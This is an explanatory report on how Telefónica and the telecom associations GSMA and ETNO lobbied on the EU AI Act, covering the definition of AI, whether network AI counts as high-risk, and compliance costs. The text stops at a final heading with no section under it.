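# Telefónica's lobbying on the EU AI Act and its AI Pact pledge

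## What was the AI Act, and how did Telefónica lobby on it?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments, then negotiated the text, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Telefónica, a Spanish telecom group that operates as Movistar in Spain and O2 in Germany, uses AI and sells services that contain it, so the law was bound to apply to the company in some form. Telefónica commented on the draft in its own publications, and telecom trade associations also lobbied on it. In September 2024, Telefónica said it had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary Commission scheme for preparing for the Act early.

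### How the Act works

The draft followed several years of softer measures. Gonzalo López-Barajas, Telefónica's head of public policy and internet, taught a class on the proposal, and the company's write-up of it, *Keys to the new European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, traces these measures to an EU strategy of late 2018. Ethics guidelines came in 2019 and a White Paper sketching a possible law in 2020. The write-up dates the proposal to March 2021, but the Commission presented it on 21 April, as Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues (2021) note in their comments on the draft for the Slovak research institute KInIT.

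The Act regulates uses of AI more than the technology itself, and its duties grow with the danger to people. It bans the most dangerous practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or manipulating people in ways that harm them. A company may put a high-risk system on the market only if it meets strict duties on risk management, data, records and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including recruitment, access to education and public services, law enforcement and the running of critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component, a part whose failure would endanger people or property. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must assess whether it complies with the rules, sometimes in-house and sometimes with an outside body.

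The rules for limited-risk systems, typically chatbots and deepfakes, are much lighter. They require openness, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or when a picture is artificial. Everything else is minimal risk, for which the Act relies on voluntary codes of conduct.

A company's duties depend on its role as well as on the risk level. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, called a "user" in the 2021 draft, uses the system in its work. Most of the heavy duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, while the deployer mainly has to use the system as instructed, have a person oversee it and monitor its performance. A large telecom company is both. Telefónica is a provider when it builds a virtual assistant and offers it to customers under its own brand. Telefónica's *ESG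 data book 2025* (2026) also mentions staff training on tools including Microsoft 365 Copilot. When staff use Copilot in their work, Microsoft is the provider and Telefónica the deployer.

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile operators, lists this change of role in its guidance for operators as one of the questions that matter most to its members and that the Act's text left to later guidance.

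The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. A risk level tied to one use fits these models badly because nobody knows in advance how they will be used. The Act therefore requires the model's provider to produce technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk" under the Act, must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations; it was not in the 2021 draft.

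The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements took effect in stages. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. As adopted, the Act set August 2026 as the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and August 2027 for high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. These high-risk dates later changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to amend and delay parts of the Act.

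### Where Telefónica uses AI

Telefónica describes its uses of AI in fairly broad terms. Around the time of the proposal, it cited its big-data unit, LUCA, its virtual assistant, Aura, and the efficiency of internal processes. More recently, on its AI policy page, it has emphasised customer experience and its networks, where it says AI brings more automation and better use of resources. According to Table.Media's *IPCEI AI* (2026), a consortium led by O2 Telefónica, its German business, applied in February 2026 for a European funding project with a plan for AI-enabled mobile networks.

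Telefónica keeps a fuller list internally. It says in the data book that staff must enter every new AI model or service in a registry, along with its intended use, test results and kinds of training data.

These uses fall under different parts of the Act. A customer-service assistant such as Aura is a clear example of limited risk. AI that screens job applicants is listed in Annex III, so any operator that recruits with it takes on a deployer's duties, even if it bought the software. AI that monitors or steers a telecom network is harder to classify, because networks are critical infrastructure but most network software endangers nobody when it fails. Where to draw the line for network AI became the operators' main dispute over the high-risk rules.

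### The channels

Telefónica has been listed since June 2008 in the EU Transparency Register, the public database of organisations that lobby the EU institutions. Its entry for the 2019 financial year is reproduced in *Telefonica, S.A* on LobbyFacts, a site that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl run using the register's data. In the entry, the company says its permanent Brussels office follows EU policy debates for the whole group and brings its "views and experience" to Europe's political leaders. The entry lists seventeen subjects of interest, including artificial intelligence, 5G, cybersecurity and trade policy. Telefónica had therefore listed AI as an interest before the Commission had a draft of the AI Act.

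Telefónica also publishes under its own name. *Keys* presents López-Barajas's class as a company position. It supports the risk-based approach and applying the rules to firms outside the EU, but criticizes the draft for defining AI too broadly. *A fit for purpose and borderless European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a Telefónica blog post from the same stage of the process, urged the EU to pass the law quickly. Both are friendly in tone, and Telefónica did not campaign in public against having an AI law.

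It is unclear whether Telefónica took part in the formal consultation on the draft, which the Commission opened on 26 April 2021, five days after presenting the proposal. A web search turns up no reply in Telefónica's own name, but only the Commission's feedback portal could confirm whether it submitted one. Telefónica did write that it had participated in "all the consultation processes" around the new rules, but the two examples it gave, the ethics guidelines and the White Paper, came before the draft.

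Telefónica did respond to other Commission consultations. Its *Public Consultation on a set of European Digital Principles* (2021), dated 11 August, responded to one held that same summer on principles such as universal internet access and digital education. The company later answered a Commission call for views on competition in AI markets, according to Giménez Rodrigo's *Artificial Intelligence and competition law* on the company's blog. Neither submission was on the AI Act, so neither should be counted as lobbying on it.

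Two associations, the GSMA and ETNO, spoke for the industry on the draft. ETNO, now called Connect Europe, is the Brussels association of Europe's large telecom operators. In a joint position paper, the two associations welcomed the proposal and its risk-based approach but asked for "more precision".

In January 2022 the GSMA's board elected Telefónica's chairman and chief executive, José María Álvarez-Pallete, as chair, to "oversee the strategic direction" of the organisation, according to the GSMA (2022) announcement. He was the first person from a Spanish company to hold the post, according to Telefónica's *José María Álvarez-Pallete re-elected as Chair of the GSMA*. In October 2024 the board gave him a further term to the end of 2026, but he had to give up the chair when he resigned from Telefónica in January 2025. The company's new head, Marc Murtra, took over its seat on the board,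 the GSMA announced. Álvarez-Pallete had become chair about nine months after the Commission published the draft Act, and he held the post for most of the time that Parliament and the Council were working on it, and when it came into force.

Telefónica's membership of ETNO and any post it holds there are harder to confirm, though it would be surprising if an association of Europe's large operators did not include Telefónica.

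Less of a GSMA paper can be attributed to Telefónica than Álvarez-Pallete's chairmanship might suggest. The association represents operators all over the world, and the board it elected in October 2024 had 26 members (GSMA, 2024). His deputies came from Verizon in the United States and Bharti Airtel in India, which had much less at stake in a European law. The association's papers are compromises, and outsiders cannot see which member asked for which sentence or which members were overruled. The chair oversees strategy but does not necessarily edit position papers.

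Telefónica belonged to the GSMA and helped to lead it, so it seems fair to give the company some responsibility for what the GSMA asked for. But a specific request counts as Telefónica's own only if the company made it under its own name. The joint paper called for a more precise risk-based approach, while Telefónica called for a more precise definition of AI. These requests sound similar but would have changed different articles of the law.

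*Telefónica, la empresa española que más gasta en 'lobby' en Bruselas*, an article in the Spanish magazine La Marea that draws on LobbyFacts, reports that Telefónica also pays the consultancy FGS Global between €100,000 and €200,000 a year, on top of its own lobbying spending. The contract covers information and communications technology policy in general, which could well include the AI Act but could just as well mean spectrum and network investment.

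### What the lobbying registers show

La Marea puts Telefónica's own EU lobbying costs at €2 million to €2.25 million for 2022, when Parliament and the Council were both working on the draft. That was the most of any Spanish company, followed by Indra, a technology and defence group, with €1 million. But Telefónica ranked 76th among all organisations in the register, and La Marea cites a Corporate Europe Observatory figure of €113 million for big technology companies in the same year.

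Telefónica's 2019 register entry declares six full-time-equivalent lobbyists, which LobbyFacts flags as so high that it may be an over-declaration. But La Marea counted a similar 5.5 for 2022 (five people lobbying full-time and two at a quarter of their time), so six looks about right. The registration was still in use in late 2025, when its number appeared in the minutes of an EU meeting, but spending totals after 2022 are hard to find outside the register.

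Between December 2014 and July 2023, Telefónica had 125 meetings, a little over one a month, with commissioners, members of their personal staffs or directors-general, the Commission's most senior civil servants. It had 13 in the first half of 2023, about twice the usual pace. The examples in the article do not show that this increase was connected to the AI Act, which was then close to its final negotiations. One was a meeting with the Commission's head of tax policy, and another was a video call on taxation and telecom regulation that Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom and Orange also joined.

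Margrethe Vestager's name comes up often in the list. She was the competition commissioner, with power over telecom mergers, and also one of the commissioners who presented the AI Act. Without the subject of a meeting, we can't tell which role Telefónica came to see her in.

On 20 November 2025, long after the Act's adoption, Telefónica held a meeting with AI on its agenda with Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. According to the minutes from EDPS (2025), the company presented its privacy and AI governance programmes and said it planned to use AI to support privacy assessments, particularly when choosing suppliers. It backed "omnibus legislation" to harmonise reporting duties and asked for more freedom to process traffic and location data. The minutes do not mention the AI Act, and the remark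 about reporting duties fits the Commission's parallel package on data and cybersecurity better than the Digital Omnibus on AI. Wiewiórowski declined to comment on the omnibus because a joint opinion with other data protection authorities was under way.

The subjects were different again when Telefónica met the EU competition chief a few weeks later. They discussed mobile mergers and the role of the large cloud companies, according to *Telefónica met EU competition chief to discuss M&A, Big Tech cloud players* (Boyce, 2025).

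The EU figures do not show how much Telefónica lobbied on the AI Act. Companies declare one total for all their lobbying, so nobody outside Telefónica can say what share of the €2 million or more went on the Act. It may have been small, since the list has seventeen subjects. The count of 125 meetings covers only the top of the Commission because, as La Marea notes, the EU did not publish meetings with lower-ranking staff. Much of the detailed drafting of a technical law happens at that level. The count also leaves out Parliament and the Council, where the text changed most between 2021 and 2024. Even if few of the recorded meetings concerned AI, that would be weak evidence that Telefónica stayed quiet on it. Nor is a high total of meetings on all subjects evidence that it pressed hard on AI.

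Telefónica's department for regulation, competition and public policy reports regularly to a board committee on the company's dealings with "pressure groups", according to *Governance information* (2026), the business-conduct chapter of the company's 2025 annual report. The chapter gives no figure for lobbying costs, and lobbying is not among the topics that Telefónica judged material and covered in detail. Those topics are corporate culture, corruption and bribery, suppliers, and network and data security.

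In the data book, Telefónica says it is politically neutral and reports no donations to parties. For its lobbying, it refers readers to "the different records kept for this purpose" and links to the EU register. In the foreword to its *Playbook Digital Public Policies 2026* (2026), general counsel Pablo de Carvajal writes openly of the "active role in shaping public policies" that the company has played for years.

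Germany requires more detail. Companies in the Bundestag's lobby register must name the specific legislative projects they work on as well as their costs. The Bundestag's *Telefónica Germany GmbH & Co. OHG* (2024), the version of 29 November 2024, shows spending of just over €1.03 million for 2023 and lists four projects: faster network construction, the retention of traffic data, and two laws on cybersecurity and the protection of critical facilities. The Bundestag's *Telefónica Germany GmbH & Co. OHG* (2026), the version of 3 September 2026, shows spending of just over €1.11 million for 2025 and lists five projects on telecom regulation, spectrum, data retention and the security of mobile networks.

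Neither list includes the AI Act. Even the earlier version dates from months after the law came into force, so the omission is some evidence of the German subsidiary's priorities after the Act's adoption, but not of its priorities from 2021 to 2023, when governments were settling their positions in the Council. Telefónica Germany also belongs to Bitkom, the German digital industry association, and any work Bitkom did on the Act would appear under Bitkom's name.

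## Which AI systems did Telefónica want treated as high-risk?

The 2021 draft of the AI Act did not list telecom networks as a high-risk use, so the operators' first requests concerned the general rules. The *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* asked for a narrower definition of AI and for a way to keep harmless systems out of the high-risk category. Telefónica set out its own position in 2023, after EU governments had proposed adding networks to the list. The company accepted strict rules for recruitment software and biometric identification, among other uses, but not for the AI that helps run its networks.

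### What counts as AI

The Commission's draft defined AI as software that was developed with any technique on a list and that produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included machine learning, but also statistical methods and Bayesian estimation, a way of revising an estimate as new data arrive. ETNO and the GSMA warned that this definition was so broad it could cover all software. Under the draft, even a program that forecasts an operator's Monday traffic by averaging past Mondays could count as AI, though hardly anyone would call it that.

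The associations argued that data protection law already dealt with such methods, though this is true only for personal data. If the list had to mention statistics, they wanted this to apply only to software that used statistics to "extract decisions from data in an automated way". They also asked for public consultation before the Commission added to the list, since each addition could bring existing software under the Act.

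ETNO's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already called the White Paper's definition of AI too broad, and recommended one written by the Commission's expert group. Telefónica's policy paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) instead recommends the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, with varying degrees of autonomy.

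Telefónica wrote that the OECD's definition of AI leaves out common statistical methods, but the definition seems to include them, since a forecast from averages is still a prediction by a machine and the OECD set no minimum level of autonomy. The company's better argument was that nearly 40 OECD members and eight other countries support the definition. A shared definition would save companies from working with a different one in each market.

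The final Act has no list of techniques. Its definition is close to the OECD's, as revised in late 2023, and depends on whether a system "infers" from its input how to produce its outputs. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, this should separate AI from simpler traditional software. Telefónica and the associations got roughly what they had asked for, but many EU governments had already accepted the OECD's wording, and Parliament's 2023 text was close to it.

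### Two recruitment chatbots

Under the draft, every system meant for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. ETNO and the GSMA found this too rigid. The draft already required the Commission to weigh the likely harm before adding a new use to the list, and the associations wanted the same test applied to each system within a listed area.

Their example was two chatbots in a personnel department, one that gives applicants information and one that decides by itself whom to recruit. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so the draft could have made both chatbots high-risk, although a mistake by the first is usually only a nuisance and the second could wrongly deny someone a job.

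Article 6(3) of the final Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement.
- It does preparatory work for a later assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. Under that interpretation, the information chatbot is probably exempt, if it counts as recruitment software at all, because it gives out general information and does not evaluate anyone. The chatbot that makes decisions is high-risk because it evaluates applicants' personal qualities, which is profiling, and the Act never exempts a listed system that profiles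 people.

Much recruitment software falls between the two. Suppose a chatbot asks applicants about their experience and ranks the answers for a manager, who then decides. The Commission would not exempt it, since ranking goes beyond a procedural task and the manager's decision does not change what the system is for. The provider also could not split the chatbot into a harmless part that collects answers and another that ranks them, because the Commission would assess the two together.

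The law now treats the two chatbots differently, as the associations asked, but it does not contain the general test of harm they wanted. The Commission says the four conditions for exemption are the only ones and that it reads them narrowly, so a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by showing that its system is harmless for some other reason.

ETNO and the GSMA also suggested three factors for judging risk: what the system decides, which methods it uses and how transparent it is. Their example for the first factor was software that chooses which customer-service agent gets an enquiry, which is fair because little depends on the choice. On methods, they said that self-learning systems could be riskier than predictive statistics, which is odd because they praised the Commission in the same paper for regulating uses of AI and not the technology.

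### How telecom networks joined the list

The critical infrastructure entry in the 2021 draft covered road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Council added critical digital infrastructure, which includes telecom networks and data centres, and Parliament kept it.

| Text | Critical digital infrastructure in Annex III? | When a listed system is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
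| Commission draft, April 2021 | No | Never |
| Council position, December 2022 | Yes, its safety components | Its output is "purely accessory" to a decision and unlikely to create a significant risk |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Yes, its safety components | It poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider has notified the authorities |
| Final Act, 2024 | Yes, its safety components | It meets one of the four conditions and does not profile people |

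Each of these texts treated network AI as high-risk only when it was a safety component, and operators worried about how broadly that term would be interpreted. IAPP's *EU lawmakers consider regulation of AI managing critical infrastructure*, a news summary from an association of privacy professionals, reports that infrastructure operators feared losing tools that made their systems more efficient.

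BEREC, the body of EU telecom regulators, described six uses of AI by operators in a draft report. In a reply dated February 2023, after the Council had adopted its position on the AI Act but before Parliament had, GSMA and ETNO (2023) called these uses "fundamentally low risk". The associations said most of them optimised network performance and posed no danger to users' safety or rights. They said little about critical digital infrastructure because BEREC had left it out of its report, but they did say that network systems should not "as a rule" be high-risk.

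Parts of the reply weaken that case. The associations wrote that suppliers often build AI into network equipment, and that an operator cannot test a system properly if the supplier controls the timing of updates. That makes it hard for the operator to promise that the system is safe. The associations also said that people "very often" supervise these tools, which implies that some are unsupervised.

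### Telefónica's low-risk claim

Telefónica went further than the associations. Its 2023 paper proposed judging uses of AI by the severity of the possible harm, its probability and the number of people affected. These tests are sensible, but Telefónica did not apply them one by one to its own networks. It described operators' uses of AI, such as spotting faults early, finding better network settings, predicting equipment failures and detecting attacks. It said the role of AI was "primarily" to optimise connectivity and customer service, and concluded that AI "under no circumstances" put anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

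That doesn't follow. If AI is primarily for optimisation, some of it has other uses, and an optimiser can also fail. The severity test favours Telefónica in most cases, since a bad network setting usually just slows connections, but not when a fault stops people from calling an ambulance. Scale counts against any large operator, because one fault in central software can affect millions of customers. Telefónica's best argument is probably that harm is unlikely, given backups and engineers on duty, but the paper gives no failure rates to support it.

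The claim also covered customer service, where Annex III can apply for other reasons. For example, an operator that uses AI to score people's credit before selling them phones on instalments would probably be using a system that Annex III lists.

According to the Act's recitals, lawmakers listed AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk because its failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and seriously disrupt social and economic life. Telefónica based its argument on the purpose of network AI rather than the consequences of its failure. The company also argued that extra rules would raise costs and hold back investment, which may be right but is not relevant to how dangerous the systems are.

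ETNO had made a better argument in 2020, when it asked whether an operator that sold a hospital an AI-managed connection would count as working in a high-risk sector. It proposed that only harm posed directly by the AI system should matter. Otherwise, the same software could be high-risk in a hospital and low-risk in an office, and its developer might not know where it would be used.

Telecom failures nearly always cause harm indirectly, when people can't call for help or a service that relies on the network stops. A rule limited to direct harm would leave out most of what makes a telecom network critical.

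### Three network systems under the current rules

The Act's recitals are closer to ETNO's view. They describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure from physical damage, or protect people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to run.

In July 2026 Parliament and the Council amended the law's definition of a "safety component". The recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that the old wording was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. Under the new rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that a company uses solely for purposes such as performance optimisation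 or service efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. But this exclusion does not apply to any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

The Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that a network system is high-risk only if its user is an operator that a member state has formally identified as critical under a separate EU directive on resilience. Two operators could therefore run the same software with only one subject to the high-risk rules. The Commission accepts that an operator may keep its status confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether Telefónica has been identified as critical.

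An energy optimiser that puts mobile cells to sleep at night is not normally high-risk. The European Commission lists network optimisation, predicting network load and handling trouble tickets as examples of uses that are not high-risk. That could change if the optimiser could switch off the last working cell in a district and had no safeguard to stop it. Its purpose would still be to save energy, but its failure could cut people off from help. An engineer could address this risk by setting a minimum level of coverage that the software cannot override, and the Commission says that backup systems count in the assessment.

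Tools used only for cybersecurity are outside too, because the recitals explicitly exclude them. The Commission's examples include decoy systems that lure attackers and software that detects unauthorised access. The exclusion would not cover a tool that also controlled a data centre's fire alarms, because that tool would have a direct safety role.

Before the Commission published this guidance, some lawyers expected more systems to count as high-risk. In *Are telcos ready for the EU AI Act?*, published by the telecom industry association TM Forum, Kimberly Wells of the law firm Bird & Bird said that operators might well find themselves running high-risk systems, citing network optimisation and network security. The draft guidelines now indicate that systems used purely for either purpose are not high-risk.

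Connected devices fall under a separate part of the Act, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. The Commission expected AI components for cybersecurity and emergency services in these devices to be high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, which cites a document seen by Euractiv. The 2026 amendment has since narrowed this part as well, so a product no longer qualifies as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

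The hardest case is a call-routing controller whose failure could cut off emergency numbers. Its purpose is to carry traffic, not to protect safety, and it doesn't fit the recitals' description of a safety component because the network cannot run without it. The draft guidelines would probably exclude it because they require direct protection of the infrastructure's physical integrity. For a tool that analyses road traffic, they treat a loss of service as insufficient. Their only example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre.

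Under the July amendment, however, the controller is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The Commission's treatment of roads supports this reading. One reason it gives for making a traffic-light system high-risk is that a malfunction could delay ambulances, so a failure that stops people from calling an ambulance should count too. The controller might still not qualify if there were a good backup, for example if phones could reliably switch to another operator's network for emergency calls. Without one, the controller is probably high-risk where the operator has critical status, which contradicts a blanket claim that network AI is low-risk.

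Predictive maintenance, another of Telefónica's examples, is also less settled than the company suggested. The Commission says that AI that detects worn physical parts can be a safety component if a missed repair could directly lead to injury. Yet it lists maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines as not high-risk, because other safeguards remain in place. Software that predicts router failures seems to fall outside the high-risk rules, but software that inspects a mast for structural damage might be covered.

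### What the operators got

Telefónica did not get networks removed from Annex III, but it got close to what it wanted for everyday optimisation, first because the networks entry covers only safety components and then, more explicitly, through the 2026 amendment. Article 6(3) helped much less because its conditions concern human decisions and assessments, so they fit recruitment better than network control.

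In July 2025, Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, also asked the Commission to leave "supportive or peripheral algorithms" out of the high-risk category. The draft guidelines exclude systems that are "merely supportive", which is closer to Eurelectric's wording than to anything in the telecom papers from 2021 to 2023. The change could have come from either industry, from both, or from officials who noticed the problem themselves.

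In their December 2025 comments on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the telecom associations Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) focused on later deadlines and made no request about which network systems should be high-risk. They also welcomed the Commission's plan to stop requiring providers to register systems that the providers had exempted under Article 6(3). Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty but cut two items from the information that a provider must submit.

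The guidelines were still a draft when the Commission closed its consultation on 23 July 2026, four days before the amendment came into force. Business groups still thought the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk, according to Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a case like the emergency-call controller may have to go there.

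## What did Telefónica say about general-purpose AI and the cost of compliance?

In its 2023 and 2024 papers on AI, Telefónica made no request about how the law should regulate general-purpose models. The company buys such models from others, and in 2024 it worried that a handful of firms control the resources needed to build them. The trade associations made the detailed complaints about the cost of compliance, first in 2021 and again in 2025. Lawmakers softened a few duties but mostly gave companies more time.

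### The burdens operators objected to in 2021

ETNO and the GSMA accepted that providers of high-risk systems should have more duties than users, but warned that the duties could be "costly and excessive". Many of their examples were paperwork, such as keeping technical documentation for ten years, recording the risks that remained after safety measures, and keeping logs, the automatic records of what a system has done. The associations feared that companies would invest less in AI or fail to comply fully.

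The associations' best objection was to the draft's requirement that the data sets used to train and test a high-risk system be "free of errors and complete". They said, correctly, that nobody can establish that a data set has no errors, and that the draft did not explain when one is complete. Any operator that trains software on years of fault reports will find that engineers sometimes recorded the wrong cause. If the software was high-risk, a data set with even one such entry would have failed the requirement, read literally.

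They also objected to repeating the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the rules, each time a provider substantially modifies the system. They said retraining usually makes a system more accurate, so only changes that increase the risk should require a new assessment. But a provider has to test a retrained system to know whether it is riskier, and testing is a large part of the assessment.

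ETNO and the GSMA called the proposed fines high and said the rules therefore had to be extremely clear, but they did not ask for a specific reduction.

They proposed three main remedies. Companies could extend the risk management they already do under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, instead of setting up a second system for AI. Every member state would have to plan for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which companies test AI before selling it. Official guidance would appear three years before the law took effect. The table compares these proposals with the articles in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

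| Objection or request in 2021 | Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of documentation is excessive | Article 18 keeps the ten years | Not met |
| Keeping logs is costly | Articles 19 and 26 require at least six months | Not met |
| Data cannot be "free of errors and complete" | Article 10 adds "to the best extent possible" | Met |
| Reassess only changes that increase risk | Article 43 exempts planned changes in systems that keep learning, but not improvements in general | Partly met |
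| High fines need very clear rules | Article 99 lowers the maximum for most high-risk duties; some rules remain unclear | Partly met |
| Reuse GDPR risk management | Article 9 lets providers combine AI risk management with procedures under other EU laws | Partly met |
| Make sandboxes mandatory | Article 57 requires at least one per member state, alone or shared | Met |
| Guidance three years ahead | Article 6 set a deadline for high-risk guidelines only six months before the duties | Not met |

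The new wording on data, which also appears in the recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, ties data quality to the system's intended purpose. A few wrong fault reports are no longer a breach in themselves, but a provider that never looked for them would still be in breach.

The ten-year rule is less onerous than it sounds. Article 18, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, applies it to technical documentation, quality management records, certificates and similar papers. The list does not include the training data, which the associations had described as too voluminous to keep in full. Storing documents for ten years costs little, though writing and updating them probably costs much more.

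The European Commission had proposed maximum fines of 6% of worldwide turnover for poor data governance and 4% for breaches of most other duties. The adopted Act set the maximum at 3% for both. For a company with €40 billion in annual turnover, the largest possible fine over training data fell from €2.4 billion to €1.2 billion. The maximum fine for banned practices rose from 6% to 7%.

ETNO and the GSMA had also wanted authorities to demand proof of compliance only when they had well-founded concerns. The Act requires only a "reasoned request", a weaker safeguard because an authority can give a reason without suspecting a breach.

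### Telefónica as a buyer of general-purpose models

The 2021 paper came out before ChatGPT and comes closest to discussing general-purpose AI in a one-sentence request that developers clearly mark the source of any pre-trained model they use. This would benefit companies that buy models. The final Act goes further by requiring model providers to give documentation to the companies that build on their models.

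Telefónica published *Artificial Intelligence and Generative AI* in September 2024, when the Act was already in force. It called the inclusion of general-purpose models a novelty and summarised the requirements, which were transparency for all such models, and self-assessment, reporting of serious incidents and cybersecurity for the most powerful. It did not object to these duties or ask for more.

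Telefónica wrote that only a few technology companies have the skills and money to train large AI models. It said these companies get data from their search, advertising and social media businesses, own the cloud computing, and can outbid others for specialists. Telefónica expected them to capture most of the value of generative AI. As an example of how control can spread without a takeover, it cited Microsoft's hiring of the founders and staff of the start-up Inflection, which avoided a possible merger review.

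Telefónica wanted competition authorities to watch for abuses of dominance, ensure fair access to data and computing power, and take both into account when reviewing mergers. It also recommended support for open-source models and start-ups, and described small language models as a cheaper alternative for some uses.

Giménez Rodrigo warned on Telefónica's blog that a company that owns both a cloud service and an AI model could refuse access to rivals or charge them very high prices. It could also make customers buy two products together, or favour its own services over those of smaller firms.

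The AI Act regulates how providers document and test their models, but it neither requires them to sell to anyone nor limits what they charge. Telefónica's main concern about general-purpose AI was therefore a matter for competition authorities, which may be why the company asked so little of the Act on this subject.

Telefónica had good reason to worry about suppliers. Its 2024 paper lists partnerships with companies including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and IBM. In Brazil, more than 11,000 call-centre workers could use a generative AI assistant, I.Ajuda, to search more than 3,000 work instructions and procedures. Telefónica reported that service time fell by 9% for consumers and 4% for business customers, but did not explain how it measured this.

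The company was also connecting large language models to its own data platform, Kernel, through retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks a question, the software finds relevant company records and passes them to the model along with the question. The model can use the records in its answer without any retraining, and Telefónica can control which data it sees. (The paper also describes one such tool as "trained with household data", which is hard to reconcile with this account.)

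The Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to the models' developers and mostly help Telefónica. It gets information about the models' capabilities and limits that it might otherwise have to negotiate for, although suppliers may raise their prices to cover some of the cost of compliance.

### The executives' letter of June 2023

Other operators did campaign on general-purpose models. In June 2023, after Parliament adopted its position on the Act, more than 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter against the planned rules. They included Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom and Christel Heydemann of Orange, according to TelecomTV's *DT and Orange join protest against Europe's planned AI rules*.

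The signatories argued that the text would heavily regulate foundation models (roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models) regardless of how they were used. They expected disproportionate costs and legal liability, and warned that innovative companies would move abroad. They wanted the law to state only broad principles, with a dedicated regulator to apply them.

TelecomTV also names the heads of Altice France and United Internet and the chair of the mast company Cellnex, but nobody from Telefónica. It names only a small part of the list, so a Telefónica executive may still have signed. If none did, the fact that Telefónica buys models wouldn't explain why, because Deutsche Telekom and Orange are also operators and their chief executives signed.

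Parliament and the Council did not limit themselves to broad principles and kept binding duties for all general-purpose models.

### Overlapping laws and their cost

Telefónica made the cost argument again, more broadly, in its 2024 paper. It wrote that the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act, the GDPR, the Data Act on data sharing, and the Digital Services Act on online platforms, can be seen as complementing each other and together protecting people's rights. But it said they can also be seen negatively, because companies struggle to work out what applies to them, do the same work twice and launch products later.

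Telefónica recommended harmonising the laws, but its paper contains no estimate of the cost and no example of two laws that require the same work. The company stressed the burden on small and medium-sized companies, which make up more than 99% of European businesses. Telefónica itself is a large operator with lawyers and compliance staff, so its other complaint, that companies working in several EU countries face confusion and duplication, is stronger.

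Some duplication is real, such as when an operator uses AI to score customers' credit. The GDPR would normally require the operator to assess the effect on customers' personal data, and the AI Act also requires it to assess the effect on their fundamental rights. Both assessments would examine much of the same information, such as whether the system discriminates. But few private companies outside public services, credit scoring and some insurance have to do the second assessment, so most of an operator's AI would never need it.

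In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. Users would also pay an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight. The Commission made these estimates before any standards existed, so the real costs could be higher. But ETNO and the GSMA offered no figures, and sums like these would hardly stop a company of Telefónica's size from using a system it wanted.

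The European Parliament and the Council of the EU answered the complaint about overlap when they amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, the high-risk rules add to EU product safety laws "without duplicating them" because they address problems specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on models. But in the same recitals they also accepted that the Act might overlap with the law on machinery, and the amendment exempts machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission may also limit the Act's duties for other products where safety law already gives equal protection.

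None of this relief concerns the GDPR. The amendment does let a company refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, when it assesses fundamental rights. The operator that scores credit saves some writing but still has to do both assessments.

### What the associations asked for in 2025

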